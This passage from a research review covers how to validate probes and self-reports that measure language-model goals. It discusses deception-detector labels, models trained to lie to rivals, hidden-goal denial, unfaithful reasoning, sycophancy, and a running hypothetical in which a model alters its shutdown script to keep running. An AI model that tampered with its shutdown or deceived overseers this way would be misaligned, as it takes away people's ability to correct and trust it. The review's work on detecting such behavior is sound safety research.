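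The mistakes are more informative because the two maps disagree there. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from a blurred picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same moves would be right on a randomly blurred map.

The map probe's labels are independent of the model's behavior, but the probe measures what the model represents about its surroundings, not its goal, which came from the prompt. Decoding the model's plans required a different probe, trained on the moves the model went on to make. After the model had reasoned, this second probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because its labels came from behavior, it cannot independently confirm what the behavior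 shows, and neither can the Gemma probe.

The researchers also replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. The model's moves did not change when they did this at a single layer, at the kind of token the map probe had read. The probe may therefore read information that the model does not use at that point.

### Labels for deception

Whether a model is deceiving someone is closer to a question about its goals, and researchers have no equivalent of a grid map to check the answer against. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label a transcript as deceptive, a researcher therefore has to decide what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. They argue that researchers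 do not yet have the clearly labeled examples they need to evaluate a detector.

One of their cases comes from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. The model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, and added descriptions of its posture and steady voice. The benchmark's procedure would label this dishonest, but the answer reads like fiction. In another case, a user told Gemma 3 27B that the correct answer to a virology question would help build a weapon, and asked it to answer with a single letter. The model gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

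A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false statements were honest.

When a researcher assigns labels by judging the model's intent, the probe can learn whatever cues in the text led to that judgment. A judge who scores the model's behavior from the same transcripts may rely on the same cues, which would make the two measures agree. Taking labels from the model's written reasoning avoids some of the guesswork. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, but it labels deception as honest whenever the written reasoning doesn't mention it. A probe that only detects mentions of deceiving would therefore score perfectly on these labels.

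Some probes take their labels from statements about the model itself. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) bases an "intent" probe on two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", each with a yes and a no answer. The researchers decided in advance which answers counted as deceptive. Such a probe is based on text worded like a self-report, even though the model did not volunteer it.

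#### Labels from instructions

A common alternative is to instruct the model to be honest in some examples and deceptive in others, and to use the instruction as the label. No one has to interpret a transcript, but the probe may learn to detect the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes performed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected whether the model was working under deceptive instructions, not whether it had deceived anyone.

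*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested existing deception probes on harmless text, including sarcasm, games in which only wrong answers count, role-play as a medieval peasant with a peasant's knowledge, and requests to recite or translate someone else's lie. The probes often wrongly flagged this text as deceptive. Affect probes trained on role instructions, like the happy and sad ones described earlier, may have the same problem.

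*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can look right in training but measure something else. In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials gets identical labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap in training "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites.

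He scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with label 1 scores higher than one with label 0. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. On a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still there. From the 0.006 alone, a researcher could easily conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The probe fitted on both kinds had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may only have read a copy of the bit retained from the prompt.

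The delivery firm's engineers have the same problem if, in all 200 scenarios, altering the shutdown script both keeps the model running and lets it finish the routes. The "self-preservation" and "finish the task" labels would then be identical, and no analysis of the activations could show which one the probe had learned. The engineers need scenarios where the labels differ, such as one where the model must shut down and restart to load the map it needs.

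#### Labels from what the model knows

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent and label knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model states it when nothing pushes the other way, and denies it only under pressure.
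- The model's training required it to absorb the fact.

Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, nearly all labeled from what the context or common knowledge establishes. They compared the labels with another language model's verdicts and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. This estimate would miss any error that appears in both the labels and the verdicts.

Their most relevant test, on hidden goals, compares two models that deny having the same goal in transcripts of the same form. The researchers had trained that goal into only one of them, so only that model's denial is a lie. A reader of the visible answers alone could not tell which model was lying, but the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The test labels came from the models' training history, not from their behavior or self-reports.

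The probe detects a false denial, which is not the same as detecting that a model pursues a goal across situations. The label also assumes that training gave the model the belief. Smith and colleagues point out that attempts to implant beliefs only sometimes work, and that checking whether one worked raises the usual problems of finding out what a model believes.

### Random labels

A probe with enough capacity can succeed by learning a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. For a probe meant to read parts of speech, the researcher assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary, relabels the text with those tags, and trains the same kind of probe on it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On part-of-speech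 tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

A control task can mislead, because a good score can come from the activations as well as from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other evidence suggested did little learning of its own still got 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This is probably because activations preserve which word the model is reading, and that is all the information needed to predict the random tag assigned to each word.

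For labels on a scale, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the real values among the examples, refitted the probe ten times, and compared the errors. What such a control tests depends on which patterns in the labels it keeps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls for probes that predict whether activations copied from one point in a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. One gave every activation at a given position the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing the position. The other shuffled the real labels within each position, which tests whether the probe can distinguish success from failure at the same point.

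The engineers could do the same with their scenario templates. One control would give each template a random label, and the other would shuffle the real labels within each template. If the probe does no better on the real labels than on the random template labels, it may only be recognizing templates.

Controls of this kind cannot show that the labels mean what researchers say they mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that activations encode the target property. For a goal probe, that property is whatever the labels recorded. A probe trained on utilities distorted by refusals would pass, because the refusals are a real and predictable feature of the model.

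### A procedure for checking the label source

The engineers can put these points into practice in four steps.

1. Write down where each label came from before fitting the probe. The record should include who or what produced the value, the text they worked from, and any other description that would give every example the same label. If such a description exists, add training examples in which the two disagree.
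2. Remove agreement with the label source from the evidence. It can show that the fit worked, but it does not count as convergence. The table lists what to exclude.
3. Fit the same kind of probe to a strong text encoder with the same labels, and to the original activations with shuffled labels. Report both results next to the main one.
4. Freeze the probe and test it on a measure that played no part in the labels, in the choice of layer, or in the setting of α.

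| Label source | Agreement that does not count as convergence |
|---|---|
| The model's choices | Between the probe and the behavioral measure |
| Statements the model makes about itself | Between the probe and the self-report |
| An instruction to act a role | Between the probe and anything measured under the same instruction |
| A researcher's reading of intent | Between the probe and behavior scored from the same cues |
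| Facts about the environment | None of the three, but the probe measures a belief and not a goal |

Freezing the probe matters because refitting it can create differences that are not in the model. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts on one Llama model. When he refitted the probe for each prompt, its AUROC for the truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which looked as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth. With a single frozen probe, the AUROC ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On the prompt where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

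When engineers fit a probe to a model's choices, self-reports are the natural measure to test it against, because they weren't used in the fitting. The engineers should collect the self-reports in separate conversations and check whether the probe predicts them better than the choices themselves do. A probe that fails this test can still forecast the model's choices with little computation, but the engineers should then report two measures of the goal instead of three.

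## Separating a model's self-reports from the behavior they describe

A language model computes each answer from the whole conversation so far. Suppose a model alters its shutdown script, and the delivery firm's engineers then ask how much it wants to keep running. The model computes its rating from text that includes the altered script. If they ask before the scenario instead, the model decides what to do with the script from text that includes its rating. Either way, the later measure depends on the earlier one, and the two can agree for that reason alone.

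### Explaining an action after the fact

People who explain a choice often give a reason that had nothing to do with it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but no one gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who knew only the situation tended to offer the same explanations as the people who made the choices. They concluded that both groups relied on common ideas about why people do things.

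An explanation like this, made up after an action without reporting what caused it, is a post-hoc rationalization, though it need not be a lie. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models with patients whose brain injuries lead them to give confident, sincere and false accounts of their own actions. A language model that explains its own action is in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's observers, because it has a description of the situation and the action, and its training text contains many accounts of why people act.

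In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A, followed by a new multiple-choice question. The models then chose A more often. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. The models wrote this reasoning before they answered, so a reason given before a choice is not necessarily its cause.

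*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also tested for unfaithful reasoning, in 15 newer models and without planting a bias. The researchers asked pairs of questions that reversed a comparison, so the correct answer to only one could be no. Models sometimes answered no to both and changed their arguments to fit. The researchers think the models were more likely rationalizing than recalling different facts each time, because the bias was systematic and models sometimes kept the same facts for one version of a question but altered them for the other.

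A model can also report a choice that it never made. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and the same activations, so no run could hold a secret choice that another lacked. When he asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. The models could report a stored choice when there was one, since they gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to number 8 when the prompt stated that it was the secret choice.

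Shkolnikov let random sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation. The models' later answers matched that option in about 99% of cases, and their explanations justified it even though it had been picked at random. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, the models repeated that reason. An engineer who asks a model why it altered its shutdown script may get a reason that existed before the question or one produced in response to it, and can't tell which from the wording of the answer.

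Explanations also differ between models in ways that look like habits of speech. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged the age of an author, learned the truth and then explained their reasoning, in 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, which none of the other five models did. It mentioned stereotypes in 68 explanations, while GPT-4o did so in 2 of 114. Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed the text or the setup. No one knows what caused each misjudgment, so some of these explanations may be right. But a count of how often a model admits to a motive would partly measure how readily that model apologizes.

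### Putting words into a model's mouth

A model's report about its earlier output can sometimes draw on more than the text of that output. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models from Anthropic, where he works. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that or if it was an accident.

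The models usually called the planted word an accident. They were right, but any reader of the transcript could tell, because the word is unrelated to the sentence. Lindsey therefore left the text unchanged and added a direction representing the word "bread" to the activations while the model processed the sentence, before the planted reply. The model then tended to accept the word as its own.

He repeated this for 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called the reply an accident. As controls, he ran the test with no added direction and with the direction for an unrelated word. The matching direction lowered the rate most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and less in many other models. Adding the direction later, while the model processed the question about the reply, did not lower the rate in the same way. The transcript was the same in all these cases, so the model's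 answer must have depended on activations from before the reply.

This meets one of Lindsey's conditions for introspection, which he calls internality. The internal state must affect the report by some route other than the model's earlier output. A model that reads its own strange replies and infers that something is wrong does not qualify. The engineers can apply this condition to any self-report by asking whether someone with only the transcript could have written it.

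In the experiment, the models accepted a word they had not chosen and made up a reason for it. In one case, the reason was so odd that the model later withdrew it. So a self-report can be causally linked to earlier activations and still contain a post-hoc rationalization.

Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and usually fail. In a separate test, he told models that he might add a "thought" to their activations and asked whether they noticed one. The best models detected and named it about 20% of the time, at the most favorable layer and strength. He also asked Opus 4.1, without explaining the setup, whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Adding a direction raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two of the replies suggested any awareness of what he had added, so counting yes answers would have overstated how often the model noticed it.

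Macar, Yang and colleagues also report moderate detection rates, with no false positives, in a follow-up paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The ability was strongest when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be, and they conclude that it comes largely from post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Models also learn to deny wanting to survive during post-training, so this stage may bias the reports that matter most to the engineers, even though it makes some internal reports possible.

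### When the question changes the behavior

Asking a model about itself before it acts can change the action. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three models on a survey experiment about affordable housing. When the models were asked for a rationale before answering, between a fifth and more than a third of their main choices changed, and the direction of the change depended on the model.

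Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how much agreement between self-report and behavior comes from this kind of influence. They gave 11 models a questionnaire and then a task, either in the same conversation or in two separate ones. There were four tasks:

- **Risk-taking.** In each of 20 rounds of a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to flip. More cards meant larger gains and a greater chance of losing them.
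- **Sycophancy**, the tendency to agree with the user. The model answered 52 moral dilemmas with yes or no, and answered each again after the user suggested the opposite. The score was the share of answers it switched.
- **Honesty.** The model answered 30 factual questions, rated its confidence, and rated it again after seeing its own answer.
- **Implicit bias.** The model sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups, and the score measured how far the sorting followed stereotypes.

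None of these is a goal in the sense used here. The study measured intentions toward particular tasks and behavior in those tasks.

The questionnaire followed the Theory of Planned Behavior from social psychology, which predicts a specific act from a person's attitude toward it, the pressure they feel to do it, their sense of being able to do it, and their intention. In studies of people, stated intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. In each questionnaire, the model rated 13 items about one named policy on a scale of 1 to 7. Every task had two policies, which for sycophancy were independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers ran each policy under 27 combinations of system prompt, random seed and temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, for a total of 54 observations per model and task. They scored how well the model's behavior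 fit the policy named in the questionnaire, correlated this with the self-report within each model, and pooled the correlations across models.

| Task | Correlation, one conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
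| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The last two columns show how consistent each measure was across the two arrangements. Self-reports of sycophancy stayed fairly similar, but sycophantic behavior did not.

Kocielnik and colleagues report that when self-reports and behavior were measured in separate conversations, 9 of the 11 models showed no positive correlation between them overall. The pooled correlation for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 0.72 in a shared conversation to −0.14 in separate ones. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.75 to 0.65) and LLaMA 3.3 70B (0.38 to 0.66) still had a positive correlation. But five of the nine had no clear positive correlation in the shared conversation either, so separation removed the agreement in four of the six models that had shown any. The pooled figures include the implicit-bias task, where correlations are mostly negative, so they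 tend to understate agreement on the other tasks.

The honesty correlation varied widely between models. In separate conversations, it was between 0.86 and 0.97 for three models and no higher than 0.15 for seven others. Qwen3-235B was one of the three, even though it lost its overall agreement. The average of 0.53 therefore describes hardly any of the models, so an engineer would need to test the particular model they plan to use.

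#### Why sycophancy changed

The models gave way to the user on 55% of the dilemmas with no questionnaire in the conversation, 0% after a questionnaire about independent judgement, and 43% after one about deferring when uncertain. The questionnaire and the task included no instruction to be consistent, but the items and the models' own ratings were still in the text when the models responded to the dilemmas. Three models, including Qwen3-235B, almost completely reversed their behavior when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation.

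A questionnaire could change the models' behavior without mentioning the task. Kocielnik and colleagues also used the Big Five inventory, a standard personality questionnaire with items about being talkative or reliable. After answering it, the models gave way on only 17% of the dilemmas. In the card game, they flipped 13.2 cards per round, compared with 8.9 when no questionnaire came first. Implicit bias hardly changed. The researchers suggest that answering questions about oneself makes traits and values prominent in the text, which influences what follows.

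The design does not show whether the items or the models' own ratings influenced the models' choices. A researcher could test this by leaving the items in the conversation and replacing the ratings with random ones. If the choices followed the random ratings, the model would be treating the recorded answers as commitments. If the choices stayed the same, the wording of the items would be enough to produce them.

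Separating the conversations lowered the correlation by 0.54 for sycophancy and 0.14 for honesty. If the shared conversation affected both measures equally, the loading formula gives a shared-error loading of about 0.73 on each measure for sycophancy, above the 0.6 in the engineers' bad case, and about 0.37 for honesty. These loadings are rough, because the questionnaire changed the behavior itself and did not merely add error to its measurement. An audit that gave the questionnaire first would have found that the models rarely defer to users, although the same models deferred more than half the time without it.

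#### What separate conversations still share

In the separate arrangement, the researchers gave the questionnaire and the task to the same model, with the same training, system prompt, temperature and seed. The policy's name also remained a link between the two measures, because the researchers used it to score the behavior even though the separate task did not mention it.

Suppose that in all 27 settings a model rates independent judgement at 6 and deferring at 3, and gives way on 60% of the dilemmas. Its behavior then scores 0.4 for fit with independent judgement and 0.6 for fit with deferring. The higher rating always goes with the lower score, so the correlation over the 54 observations is −1, although neither the model's ratings nor its behavior changed between settings. If the model gave way on 40% instead, the correlation would be +1. A correlation built this way mostly shows whether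 the description a model rates higher is also the one that fits its behavior better.

In the data from the shared conversation, the observations for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias form two clusters, one for each policy, rather than a gradual trend. Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether a larger difference between a model's two ratings went with a larger difference in its behavior under the two policies. The correlation between these differences was −0.02 for sycophancy and 0.46 for risk-taking. Risk-taking was the only task with a gradual trend within each policy, although its main result was weak.

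The same point changes how to read the implicit-bias result. Across models, the correlation between endorsing unbiased sorting and sorting without bias was close to zero, so the models that endorsed it most strongly were not the most biased. A single model can produce a strong negative correlation just by endorsing unbiased sorting every time and sorting by stereotype every time. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation was −0.97 in the shared conversation, and Qwen3-235B's was −0.01. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changed what models say about bias more than it changed their associations. If so, training affects both measures in different ways, and using separate conversations cannot remove that shared influence.

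They also gave the models fixed characters, using 30 short descriptions such as a former Olympic discus thrower, to see whether a stable identity would restore agreement between self-report and behavior. The characters made self-reports more repeatable. For openness, one of the Big Five traits, the correlation between repeat measurements rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the correlation between self-report and behavior rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Putting the same character description in both conversations gave the two measures another shared source, but it mainly changed what the models said about themselves and did not make the measures agree.

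#### The personality gap

The experiment was partly an attempt to explain an earlier result. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models answer personality questionnaires consistently, but that their answers do not predict what they do in behavioral tasks. The study measured broad traits and collected the questionnaire answers and the behavior in separate conversations, and either choice could have hidden a real connection. Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

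The later results suggest that the type of questionnaire mattered for honesty, while sharing a conversation with the task mattered for sycophancy. On honesty, with separate conversations, the best Big Five trait correlated with behavior at 0.07, while attitude toward the specific policy reached 0.53. On sycophancy, the specific questionnaire did no better than the broad one once it was in a separate conversation. Even in a shared conversation, only 3 of the 88 Big Five correlations across models, tasks and traits were significant, and only 1 of those had the expected sign, which is no more than chance would produce.

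The Big Five traits did not predict behavior even when the models played fixed characters and their answers were about as internally consistent as people's, so unreliable answers do not explain the failure. The human vocabulary of the Big Five cannot be the whole explanation either, because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found a gap between self-reports and behavior with items written for language models. The comparison between questionnaires is not quite fair, however, because the specific questionnaire named the policy that the researchers then used to score the behavior, which a list of personality traits cannot do. The researchers accept this asymmetry and argue that naming the target behavior is the advantage they meant to test.

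A question about a goal is broader than a question about one policy in one task, so it resembles the Big Five more than the questionnaire that worked. But a narrow question describes the behavior that the engineers are about to score, and the more closely it does so, the more the self-report and the behavioral measure overlap. The engineers could instead ask about an outcome, such as whether it matters to the model that it is still running tomorrow, without mentioning shutdown scripts.

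### Running the measures apart

Kocielnik and colleagues recommend collecting self-reports and behavior in separate conversations whenever the purpose is to predict what a model will do in use. Their experiment always put the questionnaire first, so it measured only how reports affect behavior. The delivery firm's engineers also need to know how behavior affects reports, and can run the same 200 scenarios in five arrangements.

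| Arrangement | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Question and scenario in separate conversations | The main result |
| Question first, then scenario | Shows how far answering changes the choice |
| Unrelated questionnaire first, then scenario | Shows how far any questionnaire changes the choice |
| Scenario first, then question | Shows how far the choice changes the answer |
| Another model answers the question from the finished transcript | Shows how much of the answer a reader could infer |

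The engineers should report agreement using only the correlation from the separate conversations. The other arrangements show how much one measurement affects the other. If the model alters its script in 70% of scenarios when it hasn't been asked to rate its wish to keep running, and in 30% when it has, then asking for the rating changes its behavior.

Researchers should also use different system prompts for the self-report conversation and the behavior conversation. Otherwise, an instruction such as "finish every task" could raise both scores. None of this is expensive. The main experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues took about 103,000 model calls and cost roughly $200.

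#### A reader with no inside access

The last arrangement in the table repeats Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers. The engineers take the transcript in which the model altered its script, remove anything that identifies the model, and ask a model from a different developer how much "the agent" wanted to keep running. If the two models' ratings match, the self-report may contain no information beyond what the transcript shows.

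The engineers can put a number on this with a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two scores after removing what a third score predicts. Let *B* be the behavior, *R* the model's own rating and *O* the outside reader's rating. Then

*r(B, R given O) = (r(B,R) − r(B,O) · r(R,O)) / √((1 − r(B,O)²)(1 − r(R,O)²))*

Suppose the model's rating correlates at 0.60 with the behavior, the outside reader's at 0.70, and the two ratings at 0.80 with each other. The partial correlation between the model's rating and the behavior, controlling for the outside reader's rating, is 0.04 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.09, so the self-report adds almost nothing to the outside reader's prediction. If the two ratings correlated at only 0.40, the partial correlation would be about 0.49.

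A noisy outside reader makes the partial correlation too high, because controlling for its ratings removes less of the correlation than controlling for a good reader's would, so the engineers should average the ratings of several readers. Even then, a high value does not prove introspection, because training may have taught the model to describe itself in ways that no outsider would guess. This comparison also does not test whether a model predicts its own future choices better than an outsider does.

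#### Checks on a single conversation

Sometimes the engineers will only have reports that the model gave after acting, such as those in a deployed agent's logs. To test how closely such reports match what the model did, they can borrow a design from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). After a model chooses between two responses, the researcher either calmly refers to the other response as the one it preferred, describes the choice correctly but presses the model to reconsider, or describes it correctly without pressure. Comparing the three conditions distinguishes a model that accepts a false record from one that gives in to pressure. The engineers could tell a model that it left the script alone when it had altered it. If the model then explained why it had left the script alone, its explanations of real actions would deserve little trust.

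A model's written reasoning can also reveal its answer before it is measured. Shkolnikov let models reason before answering a question about concealing inside information in a simulated stock trade, and in about 87% of runs the reasoning had already stated the answer by the point where he measured it. His measurement therefore partly reflected the model's consistency with its own text. To avoid this, he cut each run just before the first sentence that committed to an answer. The engineers can do the same when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a rating.

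Researchers should also record the probability of each possible rating, as Martorell and Bianchi did, instead of one sampled answer. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, the models read an equipment log and answered a factual question about it. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, even in cases where the model favored the true one. A single sampled denial may also be due to chance.

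### Whether a fresh conversation reaches the same state

The main objection to collecting self-reports in a separate conversation is that the model may not have the same goals there. A model that has spent an hour planning routes and has just learned it will be shut down has different activations from one answering a questionnaire in an empty conversation. If the model wants to keep running only in the first case, a self-report from the second would miss that goal, and the disagreement would not be evidence against either measure.

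The objection is strong for passing states, because a model's rating of its mood in a new conversation is a poor check on a probe of its mood in an old one. It is weaker for goals, because a goal has to persist across situations. If a model wants to keep running only in the last minutes before a shutdown, after a particular series of messages, that is at most a narrow tendency, and the engineers should describe it that way.

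Asking in the same conversation does not solve the problem either. Shkolnikov points out that the question is new text, so the model is in a new state by the time it answers. A report collected after the action therefore describes the model after the scenario, the action and the question, rather than at the time it acted.

The evidence from Kocielnik and colleagues also limits how much the objection can explain. For sycophancy, the models gave similar self-reports in both arrangements but behaved differently, which a shift in what the reports described cannot explain. The objection has more force for risk-taking, where the self-reports correlated at only 0.23 between the two arrangements.

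One compromise is to run a scenario up to the moment before the model acts and then copy the conversation. In one copy the model goes on to act, and in the other the engineers ask how much it wants to keep running. The model has processed the whole scenario when it gives its rating, but neither copy contains the other's output. Comparing the correlation between rating and behavior in this setup with the correlations from shared and separate conversations shows how much each source contributes. If the correlation is 0.60 in a shared conversation, 0.35 between copies and 0.10 between separate conversations, the model's own earlier output accounts for 0.25 of it and the scenario for another 0.25. Only the remaining 0.10 can count as evidence of something that the model carries from one situation to another.

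The middle part is the hardest to interpret because it could be a real tendency that the scenario brings out, or the scenario's wording could be pushing the choice and the rating in the same direction. The two copies also share every activation up to the point where they split, so whatever the model happened to compute before then affects both.

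## Reading activations before asking the question

The delivery firm's engineers also have to decide at which token to read the probe. The token that opens the model's answer to the rating question is the obvious choice, because they compute the rating there too, but a probe read there may register the question or the forthcoming answer and miss the model's earlier state. By that token, the model has already processed the question, and the activations that the probe scores are about to produce the digit.

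These two errors have different effects. The question has the same wording in every conversation, so to a first approximation it shifts every probe score by the same amount. A constant shift can't create a correlation, but it can distort a comparison of levels. The engineers' first probe score was well above the score for neutral text, and the words "keep running" in a question could have caused that difference by themselves. The answer varies between conversations, so if the probe's direction responds even slightly to whether the model is about to say 8 or 3, the score and the rating will correlate regardless of the model's earlier state.

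The leak does not have to be large. Write the score at the answer token as

*after = before + q + kR*

where *before* is the probe score ahead of the question, *q* is the constant shift from its wording, *R* is the rating and *k* is the size of the leak. Suppose *before* and *R* each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The correlation between *after* and *R* is then *k*/√(1 + *k*²). With *k* = 0.4 it is 0.37, so the probe appears to explain about 14% of the variance in ratings, although the ratings carry no information about the state before the question.

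### Four readings from one conversation

Martorell and Bianchi measured how much the timing matters in eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, which are affective states rather than goals. For each model, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations, each on a different topic. Sixty topics were ordinary, such as baking sourdough. The other 40 were meant to push one of the states high or low, such as another rejected job application or a workday in a noisy café.

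At every turn they copied the conversation, added a rating question to the copy, and left the original alone, so no later turn contained a question or a rating. They read the probe at four positions:

- **Prior** is the average over the model's latest message, before any question.
- **Start** is the token that opens that message.
- **Post** is the token that opens the answer to the rating question.
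- **Next** is the token that opens the model's following message in the original conversation, where the user simply carried on talking.

Post and Next are taken at the same kind of token after the same conversation, and differ only in the user message just before them. Start is included because Prior averages over a whole message, while Post comes from a single token.

Eight models and four states gave 32 pairs to test. The probe score had a significant positive association with the rating in 13 pairs at Prior and 19 at Post. In those pairs, it explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings at Prior and 13.6% at Post, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.37. These figures overstate the link in a typical pair because they leave out the pairs with no clear association, and the Prior and Post figures cover different sets of pairs. Averaged over all eight models, a probe score one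 standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher at Prior, depending on the state, and 0.09 to 0.33 higher at Post. The single-token readings without a question were similarly weak to Prior, with averages of 0.02 to 0.14 at Start and −0.02 to 0.04 at Next.

Between the first and tenth turns of a conversation, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the probe scores for those states fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. A researcher's conclusion about whether the models became happier as they talked would therefore depend on which measure they used. Both measures rose only for impulsivity.

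### What the question did to the probed state

The question moved the probe score at Post by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to Next. Asking how long the previous response was, which mentions no feeling, also moved it by a median of 3.1. Most of the shift therefore probably comes from the abrupt request for a number rather than the mention of happiness or focus.

The question shifted scores by different amounts in different conversations, which changed the ranking of conversations and disrupted most of the differences between them that the engineers would want to measure. Scores at Start and Next, one turn apart with no rating question between them, had a median correlation of 0.50. The median correlation between Post and Next was 0.12 after the affective question and 0.15 after the question about length.

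In a second comparison, the probe score at the start of the answer to the length question barely tracked the affective ratings. The average associations were 0.01 to 0.07, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 after the affective question. So the link between probe and rating is mostly confined to the forward pass that produces the rating. A leak from the forthcoming answer would give this result, and Martorell and Bianchi accept that the reading at Post may mix the state with the model's representation of the rating. Alternatively, the question may lead the model to form a judgment about its state on the spot, which the probe and the rating both pick up. In either case, the two measures do not separately confirm a state that existed before the question.

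The probes could instead be at fault. Martorell and Bianchi checked them in two ways that did not involve ratings. They steered each model toward one end or the other of a state, and another model judged which of two responses expressed the state more. Its judgments matched the direction of steering between 63% and 97% of the time, with a median of 82%, where chance was 50%. They also told models to answer in, say, the happiest way possible, deleted the instruction, and measured the probe score over the resulting message. The score was higher than for the opposite instruction in all 32 pairs, significantly so in 31.

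These checks show that the probes respond to the tone of what a model writes. Martorell and Bianchi grant that the probes may measure expressed affect instead of a state separate from the conversation, but argue that a self-report that cannot track even the affect of the model's last message is a poor measure. This argument is reasonable for moods, which people expect to show in someone's tone, but less so for goals. A model that wants to keep running has no reason to sound like it while listing delivery stops, so a low score at Prior is weaker evidence against a goal than against a mood.

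### Steering changes the rating, but the rating is not specific

Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models while asking for ratings. Steering toward the high end of a state instead of the low end raised the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the 0-to-9 scale, and the change was significant and in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs. In the two smallest Llama models, they repeated the test with 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had a larger effect than every random direction in four of the eight pairs tested. In the other four, at least one random direction had an equal or larger effect. Steering along the probed directions can therefore change the ratings, but in some models steering equally far in a random direction can too.

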